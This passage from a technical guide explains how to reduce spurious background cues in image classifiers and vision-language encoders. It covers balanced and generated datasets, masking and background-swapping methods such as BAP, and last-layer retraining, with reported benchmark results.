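| Searched photographs | People's time | Real throughout | Wrong labels, near-duplicates, unusual poses or distances |
| Generated scenes | A few cents per image, plus checking | Convincing at a glance, often with detectable traces | Malformed objects, missing objects, the cue reappearing |
| Edited photographs | An edit per image, plus checking | Real object in altered surroundings | Leftover parts of the cue, damaged objects, visible edges |

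Searching is slow because the missing combinations are rare. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training portraits, so finding another 1,000 would mean looking through about 117,000 pictures. A search engine shortens the work, but if it runs on a dual encoder with the same association, a search for "waterbird in a forest" may rank forests with ponds higher. The pictures may also differ in more than their backgrounds. Waterbirds on land are perhaps more often nesting or standing close to the camera, so the collector should look for similar sizes and poses on both backgrounds.

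Image generators can produce rare combinations cheaply. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports a price of 8 cents per image, so the 4,315 images for Waterbirds would cost about $345. But generators have associations too, and one asked for a waterbird in a forest may add a stream. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) warn in *From Fake to Real* that generators sometimes fail to combine the parts of a prompt correctly, and they show a generated dog with three toes instead of four.

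Their main objection is that filling only the rare groups with generated images creates a new cue. If all 4,315 images added to Waterbirds are generated, they show only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, while most of the real photographs show the opposite. A model that can distinguish generated images from real ones could then predict the bird that usually matches the background in real photographs and the other bird in generated ones. This rule correctly classifies all 4,315 generated images and 4,555 of the 4,795 real ones (97.4% of the total) without using the bird, and on new photographs it is the same as the old background rule.

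Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding generated images to a biased set can never avoid this problem, because the proportions among the real photographs stay the same and the background still predicts the bird among them. They tested the consequences with a ResNet-50 and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, on a collection of dogs and birds in which at least 95% of each class appears in its usual surroundings.

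| Training images | Worst-group accuracy on real photographs | Worst-group accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 30.6% | not reported |
| Real photographs plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Real photographs with the rare groups filled by generated images | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Balanced generated set first, then real photographs | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Training on the two sources one after the other worked best, because the model never had to distinguish them in a mixed set. Training on the real photographs first gave only 59.6%, so the order matters. The right-hand column also shows that generated images are a poor final test, because a model that scored 80.7% on them scored 48.9% on photographs. Newer generators may leave fainter traces than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did.

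Another way to avoid the problem is to remove real photographs until the rest are balanced, then add a balanced generated set with the same share of waterbirds. The proof doesn't apply to this mixture because it depends on the real photographs being biased.

Edited photographs keep the real object, so a picture of a duck on a lake can also supply a duck in a forest at the same size and angle. Editing may leave a reflection under the bird, repaint its feet, or remove a small bird altogether. If only the rare groups contain edits, signs of editing become a cue, just as signs of generation do. Editing the common groups too, for instance by replacing one lake with another, prevents this. Masks and pasted backgrounds cause other problems, depending on how the object is cut out.

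### Keeping the cue out of the text

Captions and questions can undo the balance of the images, for instance if only one caption in a batch mentions a lake. The simplest safeguard is to use one template for all four groups, such as "a photo of a landbird", and change only the name of the concept. If the captions have to mention backgrounds, they should do so in every group, and each batch should contain both "a waterbird over a lake" and "a landbird over a lake", so that these two captions differ only in the bird. The prompts used to generate images make poor captions because many of them mention the cue.

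For a model that answers in words, the question should be the same with and without the visual cue. If "Is the bird on the lake a waterbird?" appeared only with pictures of landbirds, the wording would give the model a textual cue. "Yes" should also be the correct answer equally often on both backgrounds, and the correct option in multiple-choice questions should appear equally often in each position. A small classifier trained only on the text can quickly test for textual cues. If it predicts the answers on new examples better than always choosing the most common answer, the text contains a cue.

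### How researchers built SpuriVerse

SpuriVerse combines most of these steps but starts from errors instead of a known association. It uses five stages to build images in which a cue points to a wrong answer.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing test sets, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from spurious associations and which cues had caused them. It attributed 1,717 errors to spurious associations. Two members of the team reviewed those, corrected the suggested cues where necessary, and kept 194. The reviewers' low acceptance rate is unsurprising, because the team had told GPT-4o in the prompt that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation" before asking for the cues.

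In the third stage, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence scene descriptions for each case, one with the cue and one without. The correct answer had to be the same for both. For example, if a model had wrongly reported rain because someone held an umbrella, both scenes would be sunny and only one would contain an umbrella. Stable Diffusion then made ten images from each description, for a total of 194 × 2 × 10 = 3,880 images, which cost $310.40. People checked the images against the descriptions and rewrote any description whose images did not match it. Every image in a case was paired with the original question, so a model could not tell from the wording whether the cue was present.

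Finally, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets of ten. They kept a case if any model was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue, which left 124 cases. The finished collection has 1,364 questions, with one original image and ten generated images with the cue for each case.

Some of the 124 cases may have passed the last filter by luck. Suppose a cue has no effect and a model answers half of the questions correctly either way. If the images are independent, the chance of a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction is about 13% for one model, and the chance that at least one of three independent models shows such a gap is about 35%. If the models' accuracy is 90%, the chance for three models is still about 9%. Someone correcting a different model should therefore repeat the test on that model with more images.

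The collection is also unbalanced, since the cue points to a wrong answer in every image. Fine-tuning on it alone lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, so a training set built this way should also include images in which the cue points to the right answer.

### Selecting from existing data

When nobody has labelled the groups, selection methods try to find the useful images from a model's behaviour. Many of them rank images by difficulty. A common measure, EL2N, is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities *p*(*x*) and the correct label *y*, written as a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere:

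$$\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2$$

With two classes, an image that the model assigns to the right class with 90% confidence scores 0.14, and one with 10% scores 1.27. Images that contradict a spurious association tend to score high, so keeping the hardest images should make the set more balanced. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten datasets. These are the worst-group accuracies after training on 40% of two of them:

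| Images kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Hardest by EL2N | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Easiest by EL2N | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| As evenly from each group as possible | 83.3% | 71.1% |

Choosing images by difficulty helped on Waterbirds but hurt on CelebA, so difficulty can't replace group labels. Even the last row doesn't test full balance on Waterbirds, because a 40% sample has 1,918 images and only 240 images in the whole training set contradict the association. At least 87% of the sample therefore shows the usual pairing.

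Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that in very small sets, the choice of images matters even when the groups are balanced. On Waterbirds, choosing the hardest images from each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing the same number at random, perhaps because the hardest images include mislabeled ones and ones too unusual to learn from. Excluding the hardest 3% helped when they selected 2% or 5% of the data by difficulty. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) warn more generally in *DROP* that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

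Fazla and Hashemi argue that a single difficulty score mixes up the cue and the object. A common duck scores high merely because it stands in a forest, while an unusual one scores low because it is on a lake. Their method trains two networks to separate the two kinds of difficulty. After each round of training, the first network's images receive new weights,

$$\lambda_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

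where *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on image *i*. An image with half the median loss has a weight of 0.61 and one with three times the median has 0.05, so the network concentrates on what it learns most easily, which is usually the cue. The second network trains with the logarithm of the first one's predicted probabilities added to its own output. It gains little by learning the cue again and has to learn more about the object.

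Each image then has two scores, its average loss in each network. The method first selects images with a high score in the first network, which probably contradict the association. If it is keeping a large share of the data, it fills any remaining places with the other images whose objects are easiest to recognise. Otherwise, it samples the other images across all levels of difficulty to preserve variety.

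With 10% of the data and no group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds and from 66.0% to 84.3% on UrbanCars, a set of cars with misleading backgrounds. It lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by about five points. Choosing the hardest images by EL2N did nearly as well on Waterbirds (88.1%) but reached only 28.5% on UrbanCars. These results are all for image classifiers, so they don't show that the same subsets would correct CLIP or LLaVA. The method also relies on the cue being easier to learn than the object, and could discard the wrong images where it isn't.

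A narrower approach is to remove only the images that contribute most to the association. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a few images that pair an easy cue with a hard-to-recognise object can be enough to make a model rely on the cue. In a waterbird set, these might be pictures of a wide lake with a tiny, half-hidden bird. Such images are good candidates for removal even when the groups are otherwise balanced.

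### Checks before training

All edits of one photograph should go into the same set, because having versions of it in both the training and test sets inflates test results. SpuriVerse also keeps all images of one association together, so its test measures performance on associations absent from training. Software that finds near-duplicates by comparing embeddings can mistake images with similar backgrounds for duplicates. Fazla and Hashemi found that the most similar Waterbirds images, according to both CLIP and a ResNet-50, often shared a background but showed different birds. Comparing crops of the object as well avoids deleting these images.

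Wrong labels do the most harm in small groups, where three errors among 56 images make about 5% of the labels wrong. In *Data Pruning* (2026), removing images with high EL2N scores from two simple datasets containing wrong labels worked about as well as removing the mislabelled images first. But images from rare groups also score high, so a ranking of the whole set would put many correctly labelled waterbirds on land near the top. It is safer to rank each group separately and have a person inspect the highest-scoring images.

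Counting the generated, edited and untouched images in each group shows whether the proportions differ. If they do, the model may be able to use traces of generation or editing to distinguish the groups, even when people can't see those traces. File format, resolution and sharpness are worth comparing too, because images from different sources often differ in all three.

Some cues remain because nobody tried to remove them. *DDB* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, where both gender and hair length can correlate with blond hair. Adding blond men with long hair would balance gender but leave long hair as a cue. Editors can also miss parts of the cue they are meant to remove, such as reeds or a boat at the edge of the picture, so the detector that found the cue should run again on the finished images.

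A final test that can catch several of these faults together is to cover the object in every image with a plain box of fixed size, train a small classifier on what remains, and measure its accuracy on each class in held-out images. In a balanced set, the average of the two class accuracies should be close to 50%. If it is well above 50%, something outside the box still predicts the label, and a model trained on the set could learn it. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because a classifier that always answers "landbird" is right 77% of the time when waterbirds make up 23% of the images.

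## Masking and replacing parts of the image

Editing training photographs can supply examples of rare groups when there are too few real ones. An edit can hide the spurious cue, hide everything except the object, remove the object and fill the gap, or paste the object onto other backgrounds. Covering a region can also help check what a trained model relies on, but each edited image used for training needs a correct label.

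| Edit | Example | Label | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the cue | A duck with the lake covered | Waterbird | Water isn't necessary |
| Hide everything but the object | A duck on plain grey | Waterbird | The bird is enough by itself |
| Remove the object and fill the gap | The lake without the duck | Not a waterbird | Water isn't sufficient |
| Paste the object onto random backgrounds | The same duck on a lake, in a street and in a forest | Waterbird | The background doesn't predict the label |

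The label matters most when the edit removes the object. If a picture of an empty lake keeps the label "waterbird", water is the only remaining evidence for that label, and training on the picture strengthens the association. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, label such a picture "not *y*", where *y* is its original class. They train an image classifier on the original photograph *x*, a version *x*<sub>swap</sub> with a different background, and a version *x*<sub>empty</sub> without the object. If *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability that the classifier gives to class *y*, the loss is

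$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_y(x)-\log p_y(x_{\text{swap}})-\log\bigl(1-p_y(x_{\text{empty}})\bigr)$$

The last term is 2.30 if the classifier still gives the missing object a probability of 90%, and 0.11 if that probability is 10%. Chang and colleagues also tried training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when the object was missing, but this did little to remove the association.

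With only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird". The last term then trains the model to call an empty lake a landbird and an empty forest a waterbird, which is the old association in reverse. A third class for pictures without a bird avoids this. So does a yes-or-no question, because "no" is the correct answer when there is no bird.

### Masking what the model relies on

Two earlier methods use an attribution map to choose the region to mask, so nobody has to outline objects by hand. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) first trains an image classifier in the ordinary way. It then masks the parts of each image that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, defined as those with attribution scores more than two standard deviations above the image's average. Finally, it trains the classifier on the masked images for one more pass, with the original labels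 and a low learning rate, so that the classifier has to find other evidence for the same answer.

MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 78.0% without group labels, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, the researchers first corrected wrong labels and removed pictures that contained several birds. Worst-group accuracy on the cleaned set was 80.8% with ordinary training and 86.4% with MaskTune. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60% for ordinary training on the original set, so the cleaning may have helped more than the masking, although differences in training may also have contributed.

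Keeping the original label is risky because the map marks whatever the model used, which may be the bird itself. Masking the lake leaves a duck, so the label "waterbird" is still correct, but masking the duck leaves an empty lake labelled "waterbird". Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept this risk because they want the model to use a wider range of features, even if some of them are spurious. They also found that a second pass or a higher learning rate made the classifier forget useful features. The method therefore seems better suited to a model that relies mostly on the spurious cue than to one that already recognises most of the birds.

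Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, avoid the problem by giving masked pictures no class label. They fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and keep a frozen copy of the original image encoder, *f*<sub>0</sub>. The encoder in training, *f*, learns the labels of the ordinary pictures *x* and imitates the frozen copy on the masked pictures *x̃*:

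$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\bigl(g(f(x)),y\bigr)+\beta\,\text{MSE}\bigl(f_0(\tilde{x}),f(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

Here *g* is the classification layer, the first term is the usual cross-entropy classification loss, MSE is the mean squared difference between the two encoders' features, and β is 30. The masks cover either the object or its context, and patches from other pictures can fill the masked areas. In theory, a fine-tuned model that relies on flowers will still predict "butterfly" when only the flowers remain, while the original CLIP won't. The second term penalises this disagreement.

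| Training of CLIP (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet accuracy | Average on five harder test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.2% |
| Imitation on unmasked pictures | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Imitation with the object masked, no fill | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| Imitation with the object masked and patches from one other picture | 77.5% | 53.1% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from training the new encoder to imitate the original one. Masking and refilling the object added 1.8 points on the harder sets. Because the new encoder learns to copy the original's output, the method can keep fine-tuning from adding an association but cannot remove one that CLIP learned in pre-training.

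### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Pasting the object onto a new background keeps it visible, so its label stays correct. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, marked which patches contained the bird in 287 photographs and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest of the Waterbirds dataset. They cut out every bird, filled the hole it left, and trained a classifier on random combinations of birds and backgrounds. For both kinds of bird, half of the backgrounds came from waterbird pictures and half from landbird pictures, so the method needs no background labels.

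They also ran a harder test with all 240 counterexamples removed from the training set. A ResNet-50 trained on the remaining data had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. Retraining only its last layer on reweighted data gave 15.1%, down from 90.7% with the counterexamples. The method of Chang and colleagues reached 79.1%, and swapping backgrounds reached about 92%. Reweighting cannot help a group that has no examples, but pasting can create the missing examples.

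Telling a model to ignore the background did not replace this kind of training. Roder and Schweighofer gave that instruction to Qwen3-VL, a recent model that answers in words, and its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%.

### Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) use pasted objects to correct the image encoder of a dual encoder. Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), trains the encoder to give an object the same embedding on every background. The user then freezes the encoder and either trains a simple classifier on its output or uses the encoder for zero-shot classification.

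BAP starts from the idea that the embedding of a scene is roughly the embedding of the object plus that of the background. Let *v<sub>a</sub>* be the embedding of an object alone, *v<sub>b</sub>* that of a background alone, and *v<sub>ab</sub>* that of the object pasted onto the background. The additivity score is the cosine similarity between the combined picture and the sum of its parts:

$$S=\frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

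A score of 1 would mean that the combined embedding points in the same direction as the sum. Across 300,000 combinations of COCO objects and scenes from Places365, a large collection of photographs of places, CLIP averaged 0.82 and SigLIP 2, a newer dual encoder, averaged 0.91. Both used a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Encoders of similar size trained without text scored between 0.66 and 0.75.

The approximation is fairly rough, since a cosine of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. Zaazou and Thomas note that the embeddings of natural images occupy a narrow cone. Even unrelated images therefore have fairly similar embeddings, which may account for part of the score.

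#### Computing the anchor

The first phase computes a target for each object, called its anchor. A frozen copy of the encoder embeds the object on *K* random backgrounds. If the embeddings are additive, the *k*-th one is *z<sub>k</sub>* ≈ *v*<sub>obj</sub> + *b<sub>k</sub>*, where *b<sub>k</sub>* is the contribution of the background. Writing μ for the average contribution over all possible backgrounds, the mean of the *K* embeddings is

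$$\bar{z}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k\approx v_{\text{obj}}+\mu+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(b_k-\mu)$$

The anchor is this mean scaled to length one, *a* = *z̄*/‖*z̄*‖. The vector μ remains, but it is the same for every object, so it can't help tell a waterbird from a landbird. This holds only if the backgrounds for both kinds of bird come from the same pool.

The remaining noise ε shrinks as *K* grows. Because the backgrounds are independent, the cross terms average to zero, and

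$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\lVert b_k-\mu\rVert^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

where σ² is the variance of a single background's contribution. With *K* = 10, the value in the main experiments, the noise has a tenth of the variance and about a third of the typical length that it has with one background.

Zaazou and Thomas confirmed the 1/*K* decay on embeddings of real backgrounds, but averages of independent samples behave this way in any encoder, so the check doesn't support additivity. Their more informative finding is that the anchor became more similar to the object's name and less similar to the backgrounds' names as *K* grew.

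#### Aligning the encoder

In the second phase, the encoder *f* trains on new pictures of each object on *M* random backgrounds. The loss for a picture *x̂<sub>m</sub>* is its cosine distance from the object's anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=1-\frac{f(\hat{x}_m)^{\top}a}{\lVert f(\hat{x}_m)\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$$

Images of the same duck on a lake and in a classroom have the same target, so the encoder can lower the loss only by reducing the effect of the background. The target is specific to that duck, which preserves differences between individual birds and species. The main experiment placed about 5,000 birds on five backgrounds each and trained for 30 passes through the data. The loss levelled off near 0.05, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95.

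### How well BAP works

The main test trains a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, using Waterbirds with either 95% or 100% of the birds on the matching background. A control model uses the same pasted pictures and the same amount of computation, but learns to classify them as waterbirds or landbirds instead of matching anchors. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Image encoder | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
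|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Control | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With BAP, removing the last counterexamples from the classifier's training set made almost no difference. But the encoder had already seen waterbirds on land, because BAP pastes them there. The pasted birds come from the same collection as those in Waterbirds, although the researchers excluded every bird in the validation and test sets. The backgrounds in both come from Places365. The training and test images are therefore both made by pasting, which favours BAP and the control alike.

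The control shows that the pasted pictures produce much of the gain by themselves. With CLIP and no counterexamples, they account for 47 of the 67 points that BAP gains over the original encoder. How much the anchors add depends on CLIP's pre-trained weights. Across four sets of weights, the control ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while BAP stayed above 91%. The control did best on OpenAI's original weights, where BAP's lead was under four points, less than the variation between BAP's runs.

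A second task, telling men from women on construction sites and in kitchens, gave a similar result. When every man in the classifier's training set was on a construction site and every woman in a kitchen, worst-group accuracy with CLIP was 5.3% for the original encoder, 64.6% for the control and 74.7% for BAP. With SigLIP 2 and a 95% correlation, the control scored slightly higher than BAP, at 76.2% against 75.8%.

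Zero-shot classification, which doesn't require training a classifier, improved less. BAP raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.3% to 72.1% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2.

#### Tests on real photographs

CounterAnimal is a collection of unedited photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. Zaazou and Thomas used two pairs of similar birds from it: brambling and bulbul, and ptarmigan and prairie-chicken. In the classifier's training set, each species appeared in only one kind of surroundings, but the test also showed each species in the other bird's surroundings. BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders on both pairs. In zero-shot classification of bramblings and bulbuls, SigLIP 2 improved from 36.3% to 56.7%.

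They then tested vehicles with NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. For this test, they trained the encoder on about 80,000 vehicles cut out of COCO, excluding trucks and motorbikes. They then trained a classifier to tell cars from trucks, using images in which, for example, every car was on grass and every truck on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher with BAP than with the original CLIP encoder. Since the encoder had never trained on a pasted truck, it had evidently learned something about vehicles and backgrounds in general.

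#### How many objects, and how well cut out

Far fewer than 5,000 birds may be enough. With 50 birds, each on at least 16 random backgrounds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without counterexamples stayed within 3 points of the full result. Accuracy dropped with fewer than eight backgrounds per bird. Someone correcting one concept could perhaps outline 50 objects in an afternoon.

The outlines don't have to be exact either. Accurate masks gave 91.6%, masks that cut off the edges of the bird 90.5%, and masks that included a margin of the old background 89.9%. Rectangular boxes gave 82.5%, and only 78.9% with SigLIP 2. A box around a duck usually contains some of the lake, so the cue is still in the image after the background is replaced.

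The replacement backgrounds also have to contain the spurious cue. Random landscapes would work for a waterbird but not for a pacifier, because few of them show babies. To break the association between pacifiers and babies, the pool of backgrounds should include pictures of babies, and these should appear equally often behind pacifiers and behind the objects that the model confuses with pacifiers.

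### What the anchors contribute

Zaazou and Thomas repeated the training with meaningless anchors, using one random vector as the target for every waterbird and another, at right angles to the first, for every landbird. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. It was 11.7% on the real photographs of bramblings and bulbuls, and 7.1% on those of ptarmigans and prairie-chickens.

They conclude that mapping many backgrounds to one target suppresses the background, and that anchors from the original encoder preserve the knowledge needed for new pictures. Results on Waterbirds further support the first conclusion. Worst-group accuracy was already 87.1% when each anchor was computed from a single background (*K* = 1), with no averaging, compared with 92.1% for *K* = 16, so most of the robustness on that test comes from the second phase.

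On real photographs, average accuracy on the two pairs of species was 23.1% and 14.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier was probably following the misleading background. This failure has at least two possible causes. One is the change from pasted to real pictures. The other is that all four species are landbirds, and the random-anchor training had pushed every landbird towards the same vector, which taught the encoder to erase the differences that the new classifier needed. A test on real photographs of waterbirds and landbirds would separate the two causes.

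Either way, the 90.2% would have looked like a success to anyone who tested only on pasted birds.

### Where BAP does harm

After BAP training on birds, CLIP loses much of its ability to recognise places. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on pictures of oceans, from 93% to 0% on classrooms and from 90% to 41% on ponds. Zaazou and Thomas consider this acceptable for tasks such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures, but not for driving, where the surroundings help to identify a stop sign. An encoder that can't recognise an ocean would also be a poor replacement in a model that has to answer general questions about pictures.

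Further training can undo the correction. When the researchers unfroze the encoder and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, worst-group accuracy fell sharply, so they recommend keeping the encoder frozen. BAP also requires a cue that is separable from the object in the picture. For example, it can't separate hair colour from gender in a portrait, because both belong to the same person.

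### When the edit becomes a cue

An edit can replace one spurious cue with another. If every picture without a duck has a black patch where the duck used to be, the model can answer "no" whenever it finds a black patch. It then scores perfectly on the edited pictures but still reports a duck in an unedited photograph of an empty lake.

The outline of a mask can reveal the object even when all of its pixels are gone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that a model may use the pattern of the mask instead of the remaining pixels, and that filling a region with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. Chang and colleagues removed objects with rectangular boxes because a bird-shaped hole still shows that there was a bird. For pasting, the advice is to cut along the object's outline, since a box brings the old background along.

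Blank patches are also unlike anything in ordinary photographs. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) report in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels can itself introduce bias, and that transformers can leave out information more naturally. A vision transformer processes a picture as a set of patches, so it can skip the masked ones, as in the "no fill" row of the results from Xiao and colleagues.

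Filling masked parts of an image with plausible content disturbs a model less than simpler fills do. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) compares several fills on 1,000 images with randomly masked pixels. A classifier gave the correct class a higher probability when a generative model had filled in the masked pixels than with any of the simpler fills.

An experiment by Chang and colleagues probably shows that the texture of the fill can become a cue too. They removed objects from ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes and filled the holes in different ways, including tiling them with a rectangle of the background. The test pictures with swapped backgrounds also had tiled backgrounds.

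| Training | Original test pictures | Background from the same class | Background from another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 71.0% | 47.5% |
| Object removed, tiled fill | 81.9% | 58.8% | 45.9% |
| Object removed, generated fill | 80.5% | 68.7% | 50.0% |
| Background replaced by shuffled pixels | 83.5% | 73.8% | 53.3% |

Tiling hardly affected accuracy on the original pictures but lowered it by 12 points on pictures with a tiled background from the right class. The model had probably learned to associate tiles with a missing object. Shuffling the background pixels while keeping the object improved accuracy on all three tests. The label stayed the same in this case, so the model had no reason to change its answer when it saw the strange texture.

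Roder and Schweighofer found that the choice of fill often mattered little in their method, and that even scrambled pixels worked well. Their backgrounds all have filled holes, and each background can appear behind either kind of bird, so even an obvious hole doesn't predict the label.

When an edit removes the object, a model can learn that a filled patch means "no bird", even if all four groups are edited alike. To prevent this, each picture with the duck removed and the gap filled should be matched by another that keeps its duck and its "waterbird" label but has an equally large piece of the lake removed and filled.

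Varying the edits makes any one editing trace less useful to the model as a cue. The fill can alternate between generated content, blurred pixels and patches from other photographs, and pasted objects can vary randomly in size and position. Zaazou and Thomas also slightly blur the edge of each mask and apply the same procedure to every bird.

Even with these precautions, the final test needs unedited photographs from all four groups. If worst-group accuracy is much lower on these than on edited pictures, the model has probably learned to use the edits, or something else that only the edited pictures share.

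## Choosing which weights to update and how to weight the groups

Balanced images correct a model only if training changes the right part of it. If the image encoder already separates ducks from sparrows but the classifier relies too much on water, only the classifier has to change. If the encoder doesn't represent the difference between the birds, the classifier can't recover it. Whoever trains the model also has to decide how much each of the four groups counts in the loss, because otherwise the common groups outweigh the rare ones.

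### What each part of the model can change

The image encoder of a dual encoder ends in a projection layer, which maps image features into the space shared with text. Fine-tuning can update this layer or the whole encoder. In a generative model, it can update the projector and language model. Another option is to train a new classifier on the image features.

| Weights trained | What training can change | Data needed | Risk of forgetting |
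|---|---|---|---|
| New final classifier | How much each existing feature counts towards a fixed set of classes | Tens to hundreds of balanced, labelled images | None in the frozen model, but the classifier handles only its own classes |
| Projection layers of a dual encoder | How much each feature counts in every comparison of images with texts | Balanced images with captions, and ordinary pairs | Moderate, because every embedding shifts |
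| Projector of a generative model | Which visual features reach the language model, and in what form | Balanced questions and answers, and ordinary ones | Moderate, because all visual information passes through it |
| LoRA | The layers that receive the added matrices, in the encoder or the language model | The same, usually in larger numbers | Moderate, and higher with more layers and longer training |
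| Whole image encoder | What the features represent | Thousands of varied images, real or edited | High |

These risk ratings are based on how much of the model's output depends on the trained part. They don't replace a measurement on a retain set, which contains examples whose answers training should preserve.

LoRA leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

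$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and the rank is 8, *B* is 1,024 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 1,024. Training then updates 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576, about 1.6% as many. Deleting the added matrices restores the original model. But while they are in place, they apply to every input the layer receives, so training few weights doesn't guarantee that unrelated answers stay the same.

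Training the whole encoder can bring the largest improvements but also do the most damage. BAP, which trains all of it, made CLIP almost unable to name oceans and classrooms. In a generative model, changing the encoder also gives the projector and language model features they weren't trained to use, so they may need further training too.

### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed that the features of a biased classifier can still contain the target concept. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested it on the usual pictures and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey.

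| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, usual pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any waterbirds on land still recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had features for the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions. Many of the bird features probably came from the ResNet-50's pretraining on ImageNet.

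Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with a logistic regression fitted to the frozen features of a small balanced set. A penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The researchers fitted the new layer to ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

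The balanced images should be new to the network. Reusing training images worked less well, perhaps because the network had memorised the rare ones and so separated them using features that don't generalise to new images.

Retraining the last layer on unbalanced data can reduce worst-group accuracy below that of zero-shot classification. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small two-layer classifier on CLIP's features without correcting for group imbalance. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.2%, compared with 49.7% for zero-shot classification. The classifier beat zero-shot classification with two larger encoders, but its worst-group accuracy never exceeded 62.5%.

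Freezing the features also limits how far a model can change. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape and less on texture by training it on stylised pictures, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture. They measured how often the classifier chose the class matching the shape when shape and texture indicated different classes.

| Weights trained | Training pictures | Decisions by shape | ImageNet accuracy |
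|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| All | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Last layer only | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| All | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Retraining the last layer with the features frozen moved the classifier only a small part of the way towards relying on shape. Adding ordinary pictures to the stylised ones preserved more ImageNet accuracy than freezing the features did, which is a good reason to include them whichever weights are trained.

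#### When the last layer is not enough

Last-layer retraining needs counterexamples in the balanced set. Without them, it reached only 15.1% on Waterbirds in Roder and Schweighofer's test.

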